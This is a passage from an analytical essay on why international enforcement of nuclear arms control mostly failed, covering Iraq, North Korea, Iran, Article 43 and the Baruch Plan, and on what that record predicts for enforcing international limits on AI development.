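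On 3 April 1991 the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and all work on nuclear weapons. It also had to hand over any material usable in a nuclear bomb to the Agency, which would remove it from the country. A new UN Special Commission dealt with the other weapons and helped the Agency choose sites to inspect. In August, after Iraq was caught hiding equipment, the Council demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted" access to any place, record or vehicle, and the right to fly over the whole country. The inspectors in Iraq needed no warrants, which the majority's plan of 1947 would have required for some searches.

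The inspectors used these powers despite Iraqi resistance. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots while a team photographed lorries carrying away machines for enriching uranium by a method the Americans had used at Oak Ridge. In September Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give up papers about the bomb programme. The inspectors left with the papers. Over the next few years the Agency supervised the demolition of the main weapons laboratory and sent Iraq's highly enriched uranium to Russia.

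The inspectors had no troops. They relied on the trade embargo and on American, British and, at first, French aircraft that patrolled parts of Iraq. Iraq had just lost a war to these air forces and knew that they could attack again. The voting rule also helped, because Resolution 687 kept the ban on Iraqi exports in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to prolong the ban but not to end it.

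American officials began to say that the embargo on Iraq would last as long as Saddam Hussein ruled, which gave him less reason to cooperate. By 1998 the permanent members of the Security Council no longer agreed on what to do. Iraq stopped cooperating, the inspectors left that December, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days without a new Council vote. Russia and China objected. The disarmament inspections did not resume until November 2002.

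In March 2003 the Agency told the Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway, and American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. The inspections had therefore worked, at least for nuclear weapons. But they had depended on military force from national governments, which decided when to use it. The Council could not have stopped the United States or Britain, since both had a veto.

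### Where the North Korean referral stopped

In 1992 the Agency's measurements of North Korean plutonium did not match what the country had declared. The Agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. On 1 April 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. China opposed sanctions, and the United States turned to direct talks.

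An agreement with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium programme from 1994. After the agreement collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, and again the Council imposed nothing. The Council agreed on sanctions only in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb. It tightened them several times, but a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of the sanctions in March 2024, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

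### Iran and the reversed veto

Iran's case went further at first. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In December 2006 the Council also set up a committee to supervise the sanctions and report every 90 days, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). No permanent member used its veto. Iran continued to enrich uranium, but in 2015 it accepted limits on its programme in exchange for sanctions relief.

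The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran found a way to restore UN sanctions without the risk of a veto. If one party complained that another was seriously failing to keep the agreement, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, which would bring the sanctions back. This came closer to Baruch's rule than anything the Council had accepted before. Russia and China agreed to it before any complaint was made, when they did not expect to need their veto to protect Iran.

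Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China called this illegal. They also blocked the sanctions committee's work by rejecting its legitimacy, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). The Secretary-General proposed experts to monitor the sanctions, but they never won approval. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the experts' mandate, although eleven members voted for it.

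Russia argued that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired on 18 October 2025 (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The European governments maintain that they triggered the mechanism validly and that the sanctions, the committee and the expert panel are all back in force (Security Council Report, 2025). The Europeans have the stronger argument about dates, since the sanctions returned three weeks before the resolution expired. But that does little to help enforcement, because a government that considers the sanctions void will not search cargo or freeze bank accounts for the Council, and the reversed veto cannot make it do so.

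In a new case, the Agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Board's text, quoted in the Saudi Gazette, described the Agency as "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Nuclear facilities have come under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). All of these attacks took place outside the Agency's procedure and without the Council's authority.

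Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, reports that before June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That stock contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment, by the Agency's measure of 25 kilograms per bomb. The Agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the stock remain at one site, but inspectors cannot verify this or account for the whole stock.

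On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China, though outvoted on the Board, could each veto new sanctions in the Council, so Murphy thought concrete action unlikely. When the Council met on 27 October, Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, could do little more than "invite Iran to work with the IAEA".

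Iran said in September that the military strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", and in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out, which does not address Iran's objection about military threats. When the IAEA Board met on 19 November, the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

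### The attempt to revive Article 43

The war over Kuwait briefly made it seem that the Security Council could work as the Charter intended. In January 1992 its members asked the new Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, how to strengthen the UN's work for peace. In *An Agenda for Peace*, published that June, he recommended that the Council start negotiating the special agreements under Article 43, with help from the Military Staff Committee. He thought the old political obstacles should no longer prevent such agreements, and that forces on call might deter aggressors simply by being available. But he conceded, much as Van Langenhove had told the Council in 1947, that these forces might never be able to deal with a major army equipped with modern weapons.

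He did not expect these forces soon. In the meantime he proposed "peace enforcement units" of volunteers from national armies, which would carry heavier weapons than peacekeepers and restore broken ceasefires. According to the United Nations study, the General Assembly's peacekeeping committee endorsed negotiations under Article 43, but some delegations worried that the units would have to take sides and might not arrive quickly, that governments would not want to keep troops on call, and that the Secretary-General's staff might not be able to command the units.

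None of the permanent members offered to negotiate a special agreement. Russia, which showed the most interest in the old arrangements, suggested that reviving the Military Staff Committee deserved serious study, and that the committee might take general command of operations if the main troop contributors joined it. Russia did not promise any troops. President François Mitterrand of France had offered in January 1992 to make 1,000 soldiers available within 48 hours, but for peacekeeping rather than enforcement.

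In a policy directive of May 1994, the Clinton administration ruled out support for a standing UN army and refused to earmark particular American units for UN operations. This effectively ruled out a special agreement. Britain and China did not press for one either. The Council never discussed the special agreements at a formal meeting in these years, although any member could have asked it to.

Smaller countries continued to raise the subject. Singapore proposed that every permanent member be ready to put forces at the UN's disposal under Article 43. In 1994 Australia complained that the Military Staff Committee's account of its year repeated the previous year's word for word. The committee had held 26 meetings and "remained prepared" to carry out its functions.

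Governments preferred a looser commitment, under which they could refuse each request for troops, as they could under the Uniting for Peace resolution. From 1993 the UN built up a list of units that countries might lend on these terms. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council decided to expand its force there to 5,500 soldiers. Boutros-Ghali later reported that none of the 19 governments then on the list had agreed to contribute.

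The rivalry between Washington and Moscow had eased, but no special agreement followed, so the rivalry cannot fully explain the failure of 1947. In 1997 the Security Council removed the subject from its list of pending business, 50 years after it last debated the Military Staff Committee's report.

In 2004 a panel advising Secretary-General Kofi Annan recommended deleting the article that created the Military Staff Committee. At their summit the following year, world leaders instead asked the Security Council to consider the committee's composition and working methods. The committee still meets about every two weeks. Article 43 remains in the Charter, but as of December 2026 no country has concluded an agreement under it.

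## Why governments refused an international force

A hypothetical case helps show what governments would have gained from the forces they refused to create. Suppose the Atomic Development Authority runs a plutonium plant, consisting of a reactor and a chemical works, in a small country. On 1 March the country's soldiers expel the staff, and by evening everyone knows. Its government needs about 12 months to make a bomb, by Baruch's estimate.

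### A small country seizes a plutonium plant

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the seizure of a plant a "clear signal of warlike intent" that leaves other nations free to respond without a vote. A large neighbour could blockade the country in April and invade in June, with nine months to spare. But no government has a duty to act, so each may wait for another to take the casualties. Alternatively, American and Soviet troops might both rush to secure the plant, and neither government would want the other to hold it.

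Under the Baruch Plan, seizing a plant would also be a crime, and the treaty would already have set the penalty. If that penalty were an armed occupation of the plant, the Security Council could vote for it, and no permanent member could use a veto to protect the offending country. The Council would then have to find forces to carry it out, because the plan provided no troops. In 1946 that would probably have meant the United States and whichever allies agreed to help.

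If governments have signed the special agreements under Article 43 and the veto still applies, the Council can declare the seizure a threat to the peace and try an embargo. If that fails, it can order what the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47 lists as "demonstrations, blockade and other operations". If the embargo lasts until June and the troops need two months to gather, they are ready in August, with about seven months left. This is the only design in which governments have promised troops in advance. But The Spectator (1947) pointed out that a great power could veto the use of the force against a small state that was its protégé.

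A small country without a protector would therefore probably have lost the plant under any of these plans.

### A permanent member does the same

The outcome changes if the Soviet Union or the United States seizes a plant on its own territory. Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the other powers would again have about a year's warning. The report acknowledged that Americans could take over the plants on their own soil and prepare for atomic war. By the end of that year, both sides would be making bombs, unless a conventional war had begun first.

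Baruch's rule would let a majority of the Council condemn the offender, but the other great powers would still have to decide whether to go to war. The Council's vote would make the war lawful, which might attract some hesitant allies.

Under Article 43, an offending great power could veto the operation against it. The Spectator reported a British answer to this in June 1947, from Sir Alexander Cadogan, by then the delegate on the Council. If a great power committed aggression, the states that had promised contingents could still use them against it, along with more of their own forces, under Article 51, the Charter's clause on self-defence. That would work against an invasion, but Article 51 applies when an armed attack occurs, and a government that takes over a reactor on its own soil has not attacked another country. The other states would have to wait for an attack or stretch the meaning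 of "attack", as Baruch's delegation had suggested.

The states enforcing the rules against a permanent member would also be short of forces. If the five permanent members had contributed equally, as Moscow wanted, the offender would take a fifth of their combined contingents with it. The loss could be larger under the Western rule, which allowed unequal contributions. If the United States had supplied 600 of the force's 1,060 bombers and then seized an atomic plant, more than half of the bombers would be on the American side.

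When the violator is a permanent member of the Security Council, each design leaves the other great powers to choose between war and giving in. The designs differ in how much warning those powers get and how lawful their war looks. Supporters of a force were therefore asking great powers to give up troops, bases or votes mainly for help against countries they could already defeat. This was a poor bargain for the great powers, though a better one for a small country with a dangerous small neighbour, which may be why smaller countries kept raising the subject in the 1990s. Participants in the talks and later historians have disagreed about which of several reasons for the refusal mattered most.

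### Distrust between Washington and Moscow

The usual explanation is the Cold War. If the Cold War was the cause, governments should have come closer to agreement before it began or after it ended, and the arguments should have been mainly between the Soviet Union and everyone else.

In 1947 the Soviet Union stood alone on nine of the 14 disputed articles about the UN Security Council's forces. The talks broke down in August 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. In a report from that year, now in the National Library of New Zealand, the New Zealand government saw "no very satisfactory prospects" of early agreement.

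Soviet leaders were protecting their freedom of action while the wartime alliance still held. At a conference in Moscow in October 1943, Molotov objected that a clause requiring the four main Allies to act together in any territory they occupied might interfere with military operations. Geib notes that no other government raised this objection, but the conference dropped the clause. Interest in a truly international force was also fading in the West before the Cold War. In 1944 the American Society of International Law discussed a force that could serve as a "spearpoint" for police action, but Chesterman writes that enthusiasm had waned by the Dumbarton Oaks conference a few months later.

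The atomic talks also reached deadlock early. Gromyko rejected Baruch's proposals in July 1946. Many people date the Cold War from Truman's speech eight months later, in which he promised to help countries resist Communist pressure. But the American and Soviet governments had already quarrelled over Poland and Iran, so this timing is only weak evidence that the Cold War didn't cause the deadlock.

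The Western powers also disagreed with one another. According to the United Nations study of Article 43, Britain and France wanted the Council to be able to appoint separate commanders for land, sea and air under a supreme commander, while the other three permanent members provided only for overall commanders. France and the Soviet Union wanted to require a special decision of the Council before a country could get help equipping its contingent, while the others would have let the country ask the Council to negotiate help from other members. Officers could have settled these points easily. The French and Chinese demand for a right to recall troops in an emergency was more serious, because it could have left the force without troops in a crisis.

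The best evidence against the Cold War explanation comes from the years after 1991. Chesterman observes that governments have not concluded any agreements of the kind the Charter envisaged, despite several enforcement actions. If the rivalry had been the only obstacle, at least some governments should have signed one when it ended. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because by then the Council could authorise a coalition of willing governments instead, as it had over Kuwait.

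 The Cold War may have killed the special agreements when governments wanted them, and a lack of demand may have kept them dead.

### The American monopoly

Another explanation is that neither side would take the first risk while only one of them had the bomb. If so, the order of disarmament should have dominated the atomic talks, and agreement should have become easier once the Soviet Union had caught up.

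The order of steps dominated the talks. In his speech of June 1946, Baruch said that a country needed "more than words" before it gave up "winning weapons". He was defending the American timetable, but a Soviet official asked to stop work on a bomb could have said the same. Molotov told the General Assembly that October that one side's atomic bombs might be matched by atomic bombs, "and perhaps something else", from the other.

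The American monopoly on the bomb may have been enough to prevent a treaty in 1946, but the two sides came no closer to agreement after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Wu records that the talks on atomic control finally stopped that November. By 1962 both superpowers had large arsenals and were offering to disarm together, but they still could not agree on who would command a peace force or how to arm it.

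*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The treaty did not require either of them to disarm first or to obey an international force. If this argument is right, equality between the superpowers made it easier for them to restrain other countries, but not to accept a force that might restrain them.

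The American atomic monopoly had little direct part in the failure of the Military Staff Committee, where nobody proposed atomic weapons for the international force. Gromyko's complaints there were about American aircraft, ships and bases.

### Fear of a hostile majority

If governments refused an international force because they feared being outvoted, their views on voting should have depended on how many other governments would vote with them. Both superpowers' views fit this pattern rather well.

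The United States could count on its allies and a sympathetic majority in the UN. The political scientist John Stoessinger, whom Geib cites, called this a "hidden veto". In September 1947 Marshall told the General Assembly that his government would accept ending the veto on the peaceful settlement of disputes and the admission of new members, but he did not offer to end it on the use of force. Cordell Hull, Secretary of State for most of the war, had told leading senators that the United States proposed the veto for its own benefit. Baruch's atomic treaty was an exception, but the United States ran little risk of losing a vote under it. The American majority disappeared after many former colonies joined the UN, and in 1970 the United States cast its first veto.

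Washington disliked being outvoted as much as Moscow did, but Moscow expected to be outvoted much more often. It had been heavily outvoted on the Atomic Energy Commission's later reports, so Gromyko had good reason to fear a control agency with the same majority.

The same fear explains much less about the Council's forces, because the Soviet Union could have vetoed any operation. In 1944 Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, advised Churchill that requiring unanimity might stop wise action, but would also prevent Russia from doing things that Britain and the United States opposed. He was too hopeful, because a veto in the Council could not stop the Soviet army. Gromyko similarly worried that his veto could not keep the United States from using American squadrons on its own.

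### Troops, commanders and parliaments

Governments may simply have been unwilling to lose control of their own soldiers. If so, allies as well as rivals would probably have resisted binding promises and preferred arrangements that let them refuse.

Even the articles that all five powers accepted in 1947 left each country a good deal of control over its own contingent, including during an operation. The Soviet Union went further and rejected Article 34, which would have required a country to tell the Council if it moved its contingent far enough to affect its availability. The other four accepted this modest requirement.

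Ridgway thought the United States would have to treat any corps it promised as lost, and governments in the 1990s still preferred lists of units they could withhold. Countries without a permanent seat on the Security Council had even more reason for caution, because they could not veto an operation. Article 44 of the Charter lets a country outside the Council take part in decisions about the use of its own troops, but it can still be outvoted.

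However, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all opposed the right of recall, which a government concerned only with keeping its soldiers would have welcomed. They may have been willing to risk a small contingent but not a large one, so reluctance to give up troops might have produced a small force rather than none.

Legislatures protecting their power over war are harder to blame. No special agreement ever reached a parliament, so none was rejected. Congress had passed a law in 1945 setting out how to approve one, which makes it less likely that the US government held back because it expected a rejection. Soviet leaders refused even though they had no independent legislature to worry about.

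Congress did affect the terms, however. At the 1943 Tehran conference, Stalin doubted that Congress would let the United States join a body whose decisions bound every country. In December 1944 the State Department warned that giving up great-power unanimity would alienate supporters of the new organisation and give isolationists "a powerful weapon". Baruch made his offer "subject of course to our constitutional processes", and Article 43 requires signatories to ratify their agreements through their own processes. Fear of Congress helps to explain why American officials wanted a veto and a fixed list of forces, though the talks failed before any agreement reached Congress.

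### A force strong enough to defeat a great power

An international force strong enough to defeat a great power could defeat any other country too, but a weaker force could police only weak countries. In 1961 a Soviet writer, whose name Geib gives as Y. Koravin, made this objection to creating an international army before disarmament. If the army were stronger than the Soviet and American armies, he wrote, the result would be an unprecedented "supermilitarism". If it acted only against small countries, it would perpetuate "extreme inequality".

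It is hard to find a size in between. Suppose five powers have armies with strengths of 100, 80, 40, 30 and 20, and each promises a tenth to an international force, giving it a strength of 27. If the strongest power, A, breaks the rules and takes back its contingent, the force has 17 against A's 100. To defeat A, the other four would have to contribute about 60 per cent of their armies.

| Power | Strength at first | Contribution to the force | Strength kept at home |
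|---|---|---|---|
| A, the offender | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| C | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| D | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| E | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The force now has a strength of 102, barely more than A's but more than three times that of B's remaining army, so B's safety depends on whoever commands the force. A sees four countries assembling an army just large enough to defeat it, which gives it a strong reason to enlarge its own.

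Disarmament would allow a much smaller international force, but that force would still have to be the strongest army in the world. In February 1960 Christian Herter, the American Secretary of State, proposed cutting national forces until no country or group of countries could effectively oppose enforcement. If all five powers cut their armies to a tenth, A would have 10 and a force of 12 could defeat it, but Schelling's problem of rearmament would remain.

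At the UN Security Council's *140th meeting* (1947), Muniz of Brazil said the Charter assumed that a coalition of peaceful countries would be stronger than any coalition of aggressors. A coalition that forms only in a crisis does not threaten anyone the rest of the time, but nobody can be sure that it will form. Muniz thought that a more adequate system would require nations to limit their sovereignty and move towards a real federal state. Johnson of the United States had made a similar point at the Council's *138th meeting* (1947), saying that the UN was "not a world government" and so could not have a permanent army of its own as nations did.

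This dilemma convincingly explains why governments never created a force that could police great powers, but not why they failed to create a smaller one. In 1947 the five powers disagreed widely about the size of the Council's force, and the United States wanted a much larger one than the Soviet Union did. The force Moscow wanted could hardly have threatened either superpower, yet the five could not agree to create even that.

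### The historians' dispute over responsibility

Historians who blame the American terms have a good deal of evidence. Wu criticises the American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what Moscow required. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Hatz also reports that Zaidi and Allan Dafoe think growing Soviet-American tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics together wore away the early support for international control.

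In 1947 the majority improved the terms by proposing fixed quotas for plants and stockpiles. If the terms were decisive, this should have brought some Soviet movement, but Moscow was not persuaded. However, the United States never offered what Gromyko had asked for, which was to destroy its bombs early and leave the veto alone. The response to the quota proposal alone therefore does not show how Stalin would have answered a more generous offer.

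Other historians doubt that any offer would have worked, though Holloway, writing for the Wilson Center, does not go quite that far. Stalin would probably have refused any plan under which inspectors could find his bomb programme and stop it. His crash programme began ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko was later certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But Stalin would presumably have signed Gromyko's draft, which banned the bomb but provided no inspectors to look for a Soviet one.

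These views are compatible. The American terms may have been unacceptable to any Soviet government, and Stalin's government may have been determined to have a bomb whatever the terms. A fairer offer might then have failed too, though it would have been clearer who was refusing. American ratification, which is often left out of this argument, was also uncertain. If Stalin had accepted the Baruch Plan, the Senate would still have had to approve a treaty that gave American plants to an international body and eventually ended the American arsenal, and it might have refused.

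Joseph Baratta, a historian of the movement for world federation, recounts in *Oppenheimer on Ending the Nuclear Arms Race* (2024) how Oppenheimer told Baruch that an effective plan would mean "world government in the field of atomic energy". International law would have to apply to individual citizens, as American federal law does, and nations would have to delegate part of their sovereignty. Oppenheimer believed the Authority could have such powers without any change to the Charter's veto.

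At a meeting with Baruch's team in May 1946, Acheson said scornfully that there were only two ways to go beyond the warning system in his report. Nations could agree by treaty to fight a violator, which he thought meant little, or set up a world government that would treat every war as a civil war, which he thought meant nothing at all. He later explained that a government needs the acceptance of about 95 per cent of its people and stops working when 20 per cent refuse to accept it.

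The Baruch Plan would have created a world government for one industry, but in its use of force it was closer to an alliance. The Authority would have owned mines and plants inside every country, made final decisions about them and licensed other people's work. Baruch also mentioned trials of individuals, which fits Oppenheimer's idea of law. But the Authority would have had no police able to arrest anyone against a government's wishes, and the plan relied on national armies to punish a state. Governments would therefore have given up much of the sovereignty that a world government would need without getting the protection that one is supposed to provide.

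In September 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, a senior Soviet leader, told a meeting of Communist parties that the campaign for world government was a cover for American expansion. Soviet officials who believed this would have distrusted the Authority however carefully its designers limited its powers.

### What the evidence can separate

The different periods allow a rough comparison, because some of the suspected causes were absent in some of them.

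| Period | Soviet-American rivalry | American atomic monopoly | Reluctance to promise troops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944–1945 | Limited by the wartime alliance | Only from July 1945 | Present | A promise in the Charter, but no units |
| 1946–1948 | Growing quickly | Yes | Present | No special agreements and no atomic treaty |
| 1961–1962 | Severe | No | Present | General principles, but no agreed force |
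| 1992–1994 | Much weaker | No | Present | Lists of units that governments could withhold |

Neither the American atomic monopoly nor a severe rivalry was necessary for the failure to commit troops, since governments also failed to commit them when each was absent. Either may have been enough to cause the failure in 1946. An independent legislature was not necessary either, since the Soviet Union refused without one. These are only four cases, and they are not independent, since the diplomats of 1992 knew what had happened in 1947.

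The evidence is much less helpful about Soviet motives in 1946. The Soviet government would have rejected the Baruch Plan whether it feared a hostile majority or was determined to build a bomb. Even if the bomb was its real reason, it would have complained about the majority, because that was more respectable than admitting it wanted a bomb. The Soviet reaction to the quotas of 1947 is weak evidence that the bomb was the motive. Quotas would have reduced the majority's freedom to decide where plants went, but they would not have removed the majority.

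Reluctance to lose troops is also hard to tell apart from distrust of any armed body that a government does not control, because most of the plans would have provoked both. Trygve Lie's proposed UN guard comes closest to separating them. It would have recruited its men internationally, so no country would have had to give up a regiment. With only a few thousand guards, it could not have threatened a great power, and other governments had little to fear from it. According to Geib, the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, still attacked it as an attempt to bypass the Security Council, and many other governments were wary of it. They seem to have objected to the UN having armed men of its own at all.

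## What the record predicts for international limits on artificial intelligence

Governments have not agreed on any binding international limit on how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system may be, so predictions of how they might enforce one have to draw on experience with other technologies. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous calculation on thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips. Many proposals for a limit would control the chips, much as the planners of 1946 wanted to control uranium.

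### What AI researchers took from 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons that might apply to AI. Encouragingly, proposals for international control that would normally look naive became official American policy within months, with support from people who cared mainly about national power. But they think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail, and that clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have saved them.

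Two obstacles would have troubled any negotiator. The first was that control had to be handed over in stages, and each stage would help one side more than the other. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained in 1946 that under the Baruch Plan Moscow had only "two cards", its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. The second was a trade-off between transparency and security, because inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

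Both obstacles would reappear in an AI treaty. If every country began by declaring its chips, the declaration would do the most harm to a country that had few and wanted to hide how few from its rivals. A list of data centres would also show an enemy where to attack.

Zaidi and Dafoe agree with Acheson that the veto did not matter, calling it "strategically irrelevant". But it would matter when a great power protects a smaller one, and AI could easily produce such cases because American companies build data centres abroad. If inspectors accused a small country of training a forbidden model in an American-owned data centre, the United States could veto Security Council action.

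Later researchers have mostly treated the failed 1946 plan for atomic control as a warning. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a review of 43 works, argue that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. They doubt that the major powers will agree on much before sharing an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) are more willing to revive international control, although they admit that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent. A blog post, Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

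The campaign group ControlAI also wants an international body. Its paper *Cold War to Code War* blames the failure of the Baruch Plan on countries' resistance to giving up sovereignty, but describes giving it up in arms control as "largely symbolic". That description doesn't fit 1946 very well, because the Atomic Development Authority would have owned mines and plants inside the Soviet Union, and Stalin would have had to stop building a bomb.

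### Who would enforce an AI treaty

The most common proposal is an agency modelled on the IAEA. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested one in 2023. The agency's inspectors would look for violations and its board would judge them. But *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the IAEA cannot take action itself. An AI agency built the same way would depend on the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have a veto. In another version, the agency would certify national regulators and leave enforcement to each country's courts and police.

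Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes enforcing limits on AI through trade. According to Hatz, member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely and together restrict essential inputs to countries that stayed out. Refusing to sell chips requires no soldiers, but it works only while outsiders cannot make good chips themselves. It would also do little to restrain a member that controls the supply. If the United States broke the rules, the other members could hardly punish it by withholding chips that American companies design.

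Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) describe a system with no international agency. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a country that tried to dominate the world with a superhuman AI would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. Each power would watch the others, and would decide and act alone.

| | Who detects a violation | Who decides | Who compels | If the United States or China is the violator |
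|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | The agency's inspectors | Its board, then the Security Council | Member states | It can veto its own punishment |
| Chips for Peace | National regulators | Member governments | Members that export chips | An embargo works only if it needs imported chips |
| MAIM | Each power's intelligence services | Each power for itself | Each power, by sabotage | Rivals can act, but risk a war |

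MAIM is the only one of these proposals that directly threatens a great power. It resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which also left other nations to respond to a violation, but the report's plan included danger signals that would show them when a violation had begun. A data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside much like one training a harmless model, so a government could easily attack the wrong building or attack the right one too late.

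Strong states have let each other inspect their weapons without an enforcer. Under the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, each side inspected the other and both had to agree on how to settle complaints. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, and that the United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would still observe the limits on warheads, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before.

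### Predictions that could fail

The atomic record suggests several predictions about AI. They need a deadline to be testable, and the end of 2030 is a reasonable one.

- Governments will accept reporting and inspection before they accept penalties. A treaty that fixed penalties for AI violations before it let inspectors in would refute this.
- The leading AI power and its main challenger will both refuse an independent enforcement force. Either one could refute this by offering troops, or control of its data centres, to a body it could not overrule.
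- Compulsion will stay with states or coalitions of states. An international body that closed a data centre on its own authority would refute this.
- Compulsion will reach weak states more readily than strong ones. This would fail if other countries stopped an American or Chinese training project while smaller countries carried on with similar ones.

A riskier forecast, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is that the United States and China will agree to restrict other countries' AI before they accept binding limits on their own AI. A sceptic who expects no agreement at all would reject this forecast, so we would learn more if it came true.

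### Conduct in 2025 and 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

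The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so it fits the predicted order, with inspection now and perhaps compulsion later. But only one government signed it, along with companies based in that country. It gave no foreign inspector the right to enter an American data centre, so it provides little evidence of what states will accept from one another.

Even invited inspectors have had trouble publishing their evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could have helped other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal. In *Measurements for understanding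 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

This is the trade-off between transparency and security on a small scale. If a company that wants to be inspected withholds this much from its commercial rivals, a government will presumably withhold more from its military rivals. Trade secrets have obstructed inspection before. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons partly to protect proprietary information.

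In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. China has been friendlier to global bodies. In July 2025 it published an action plan for AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it didn't offer to put its own data centres under anyone else's control.

NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that Chinese proposals for regulation would probably hurt the United States more than other countries. It says Beijing uses the language of multilateral cooperation to build a structure in which China sets the rules. Gromyko made much the same complaint about an American majority in 1947. A think tank does not speak for the government, but the United States now seems to fear being outvoted, as the Soviet Union did then, now that the majority in the UN has changed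 sides.

The UN's AI bodies cannot compel anyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts to report on AI and a regular meeting where governments can discuss it. Chesterman, who worked for an earlier UN advisory group on AI, cites the group's finding that the wealthy G7 countries had all joined every prominent international governance effort it examined, while more than a hundred countries had joined none.

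This evidence is consistent with the predictions about an independent force and about who would compel compliance, but supports them only weakly. No government appears to have proposed such a force for AI, so neither Washington nor Beijing has had to refuse one, and almost any sceptic in 2024 would have expected the same outcome.

American controls on chip exports match the predictions less well. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. As predicted, a state is doing the compelling, but it acted without waiting for a treaty or inspectors, and its main target was the strongest challenger. Weak states had little advanced AI to restrain, and a supplier can refuse to sell to a strong country without fighting it. The prediction that weak states are compelled first should therefore cover only force, and perhaps financial sanctions, but not refusals to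 sell something that only a few countries can make.

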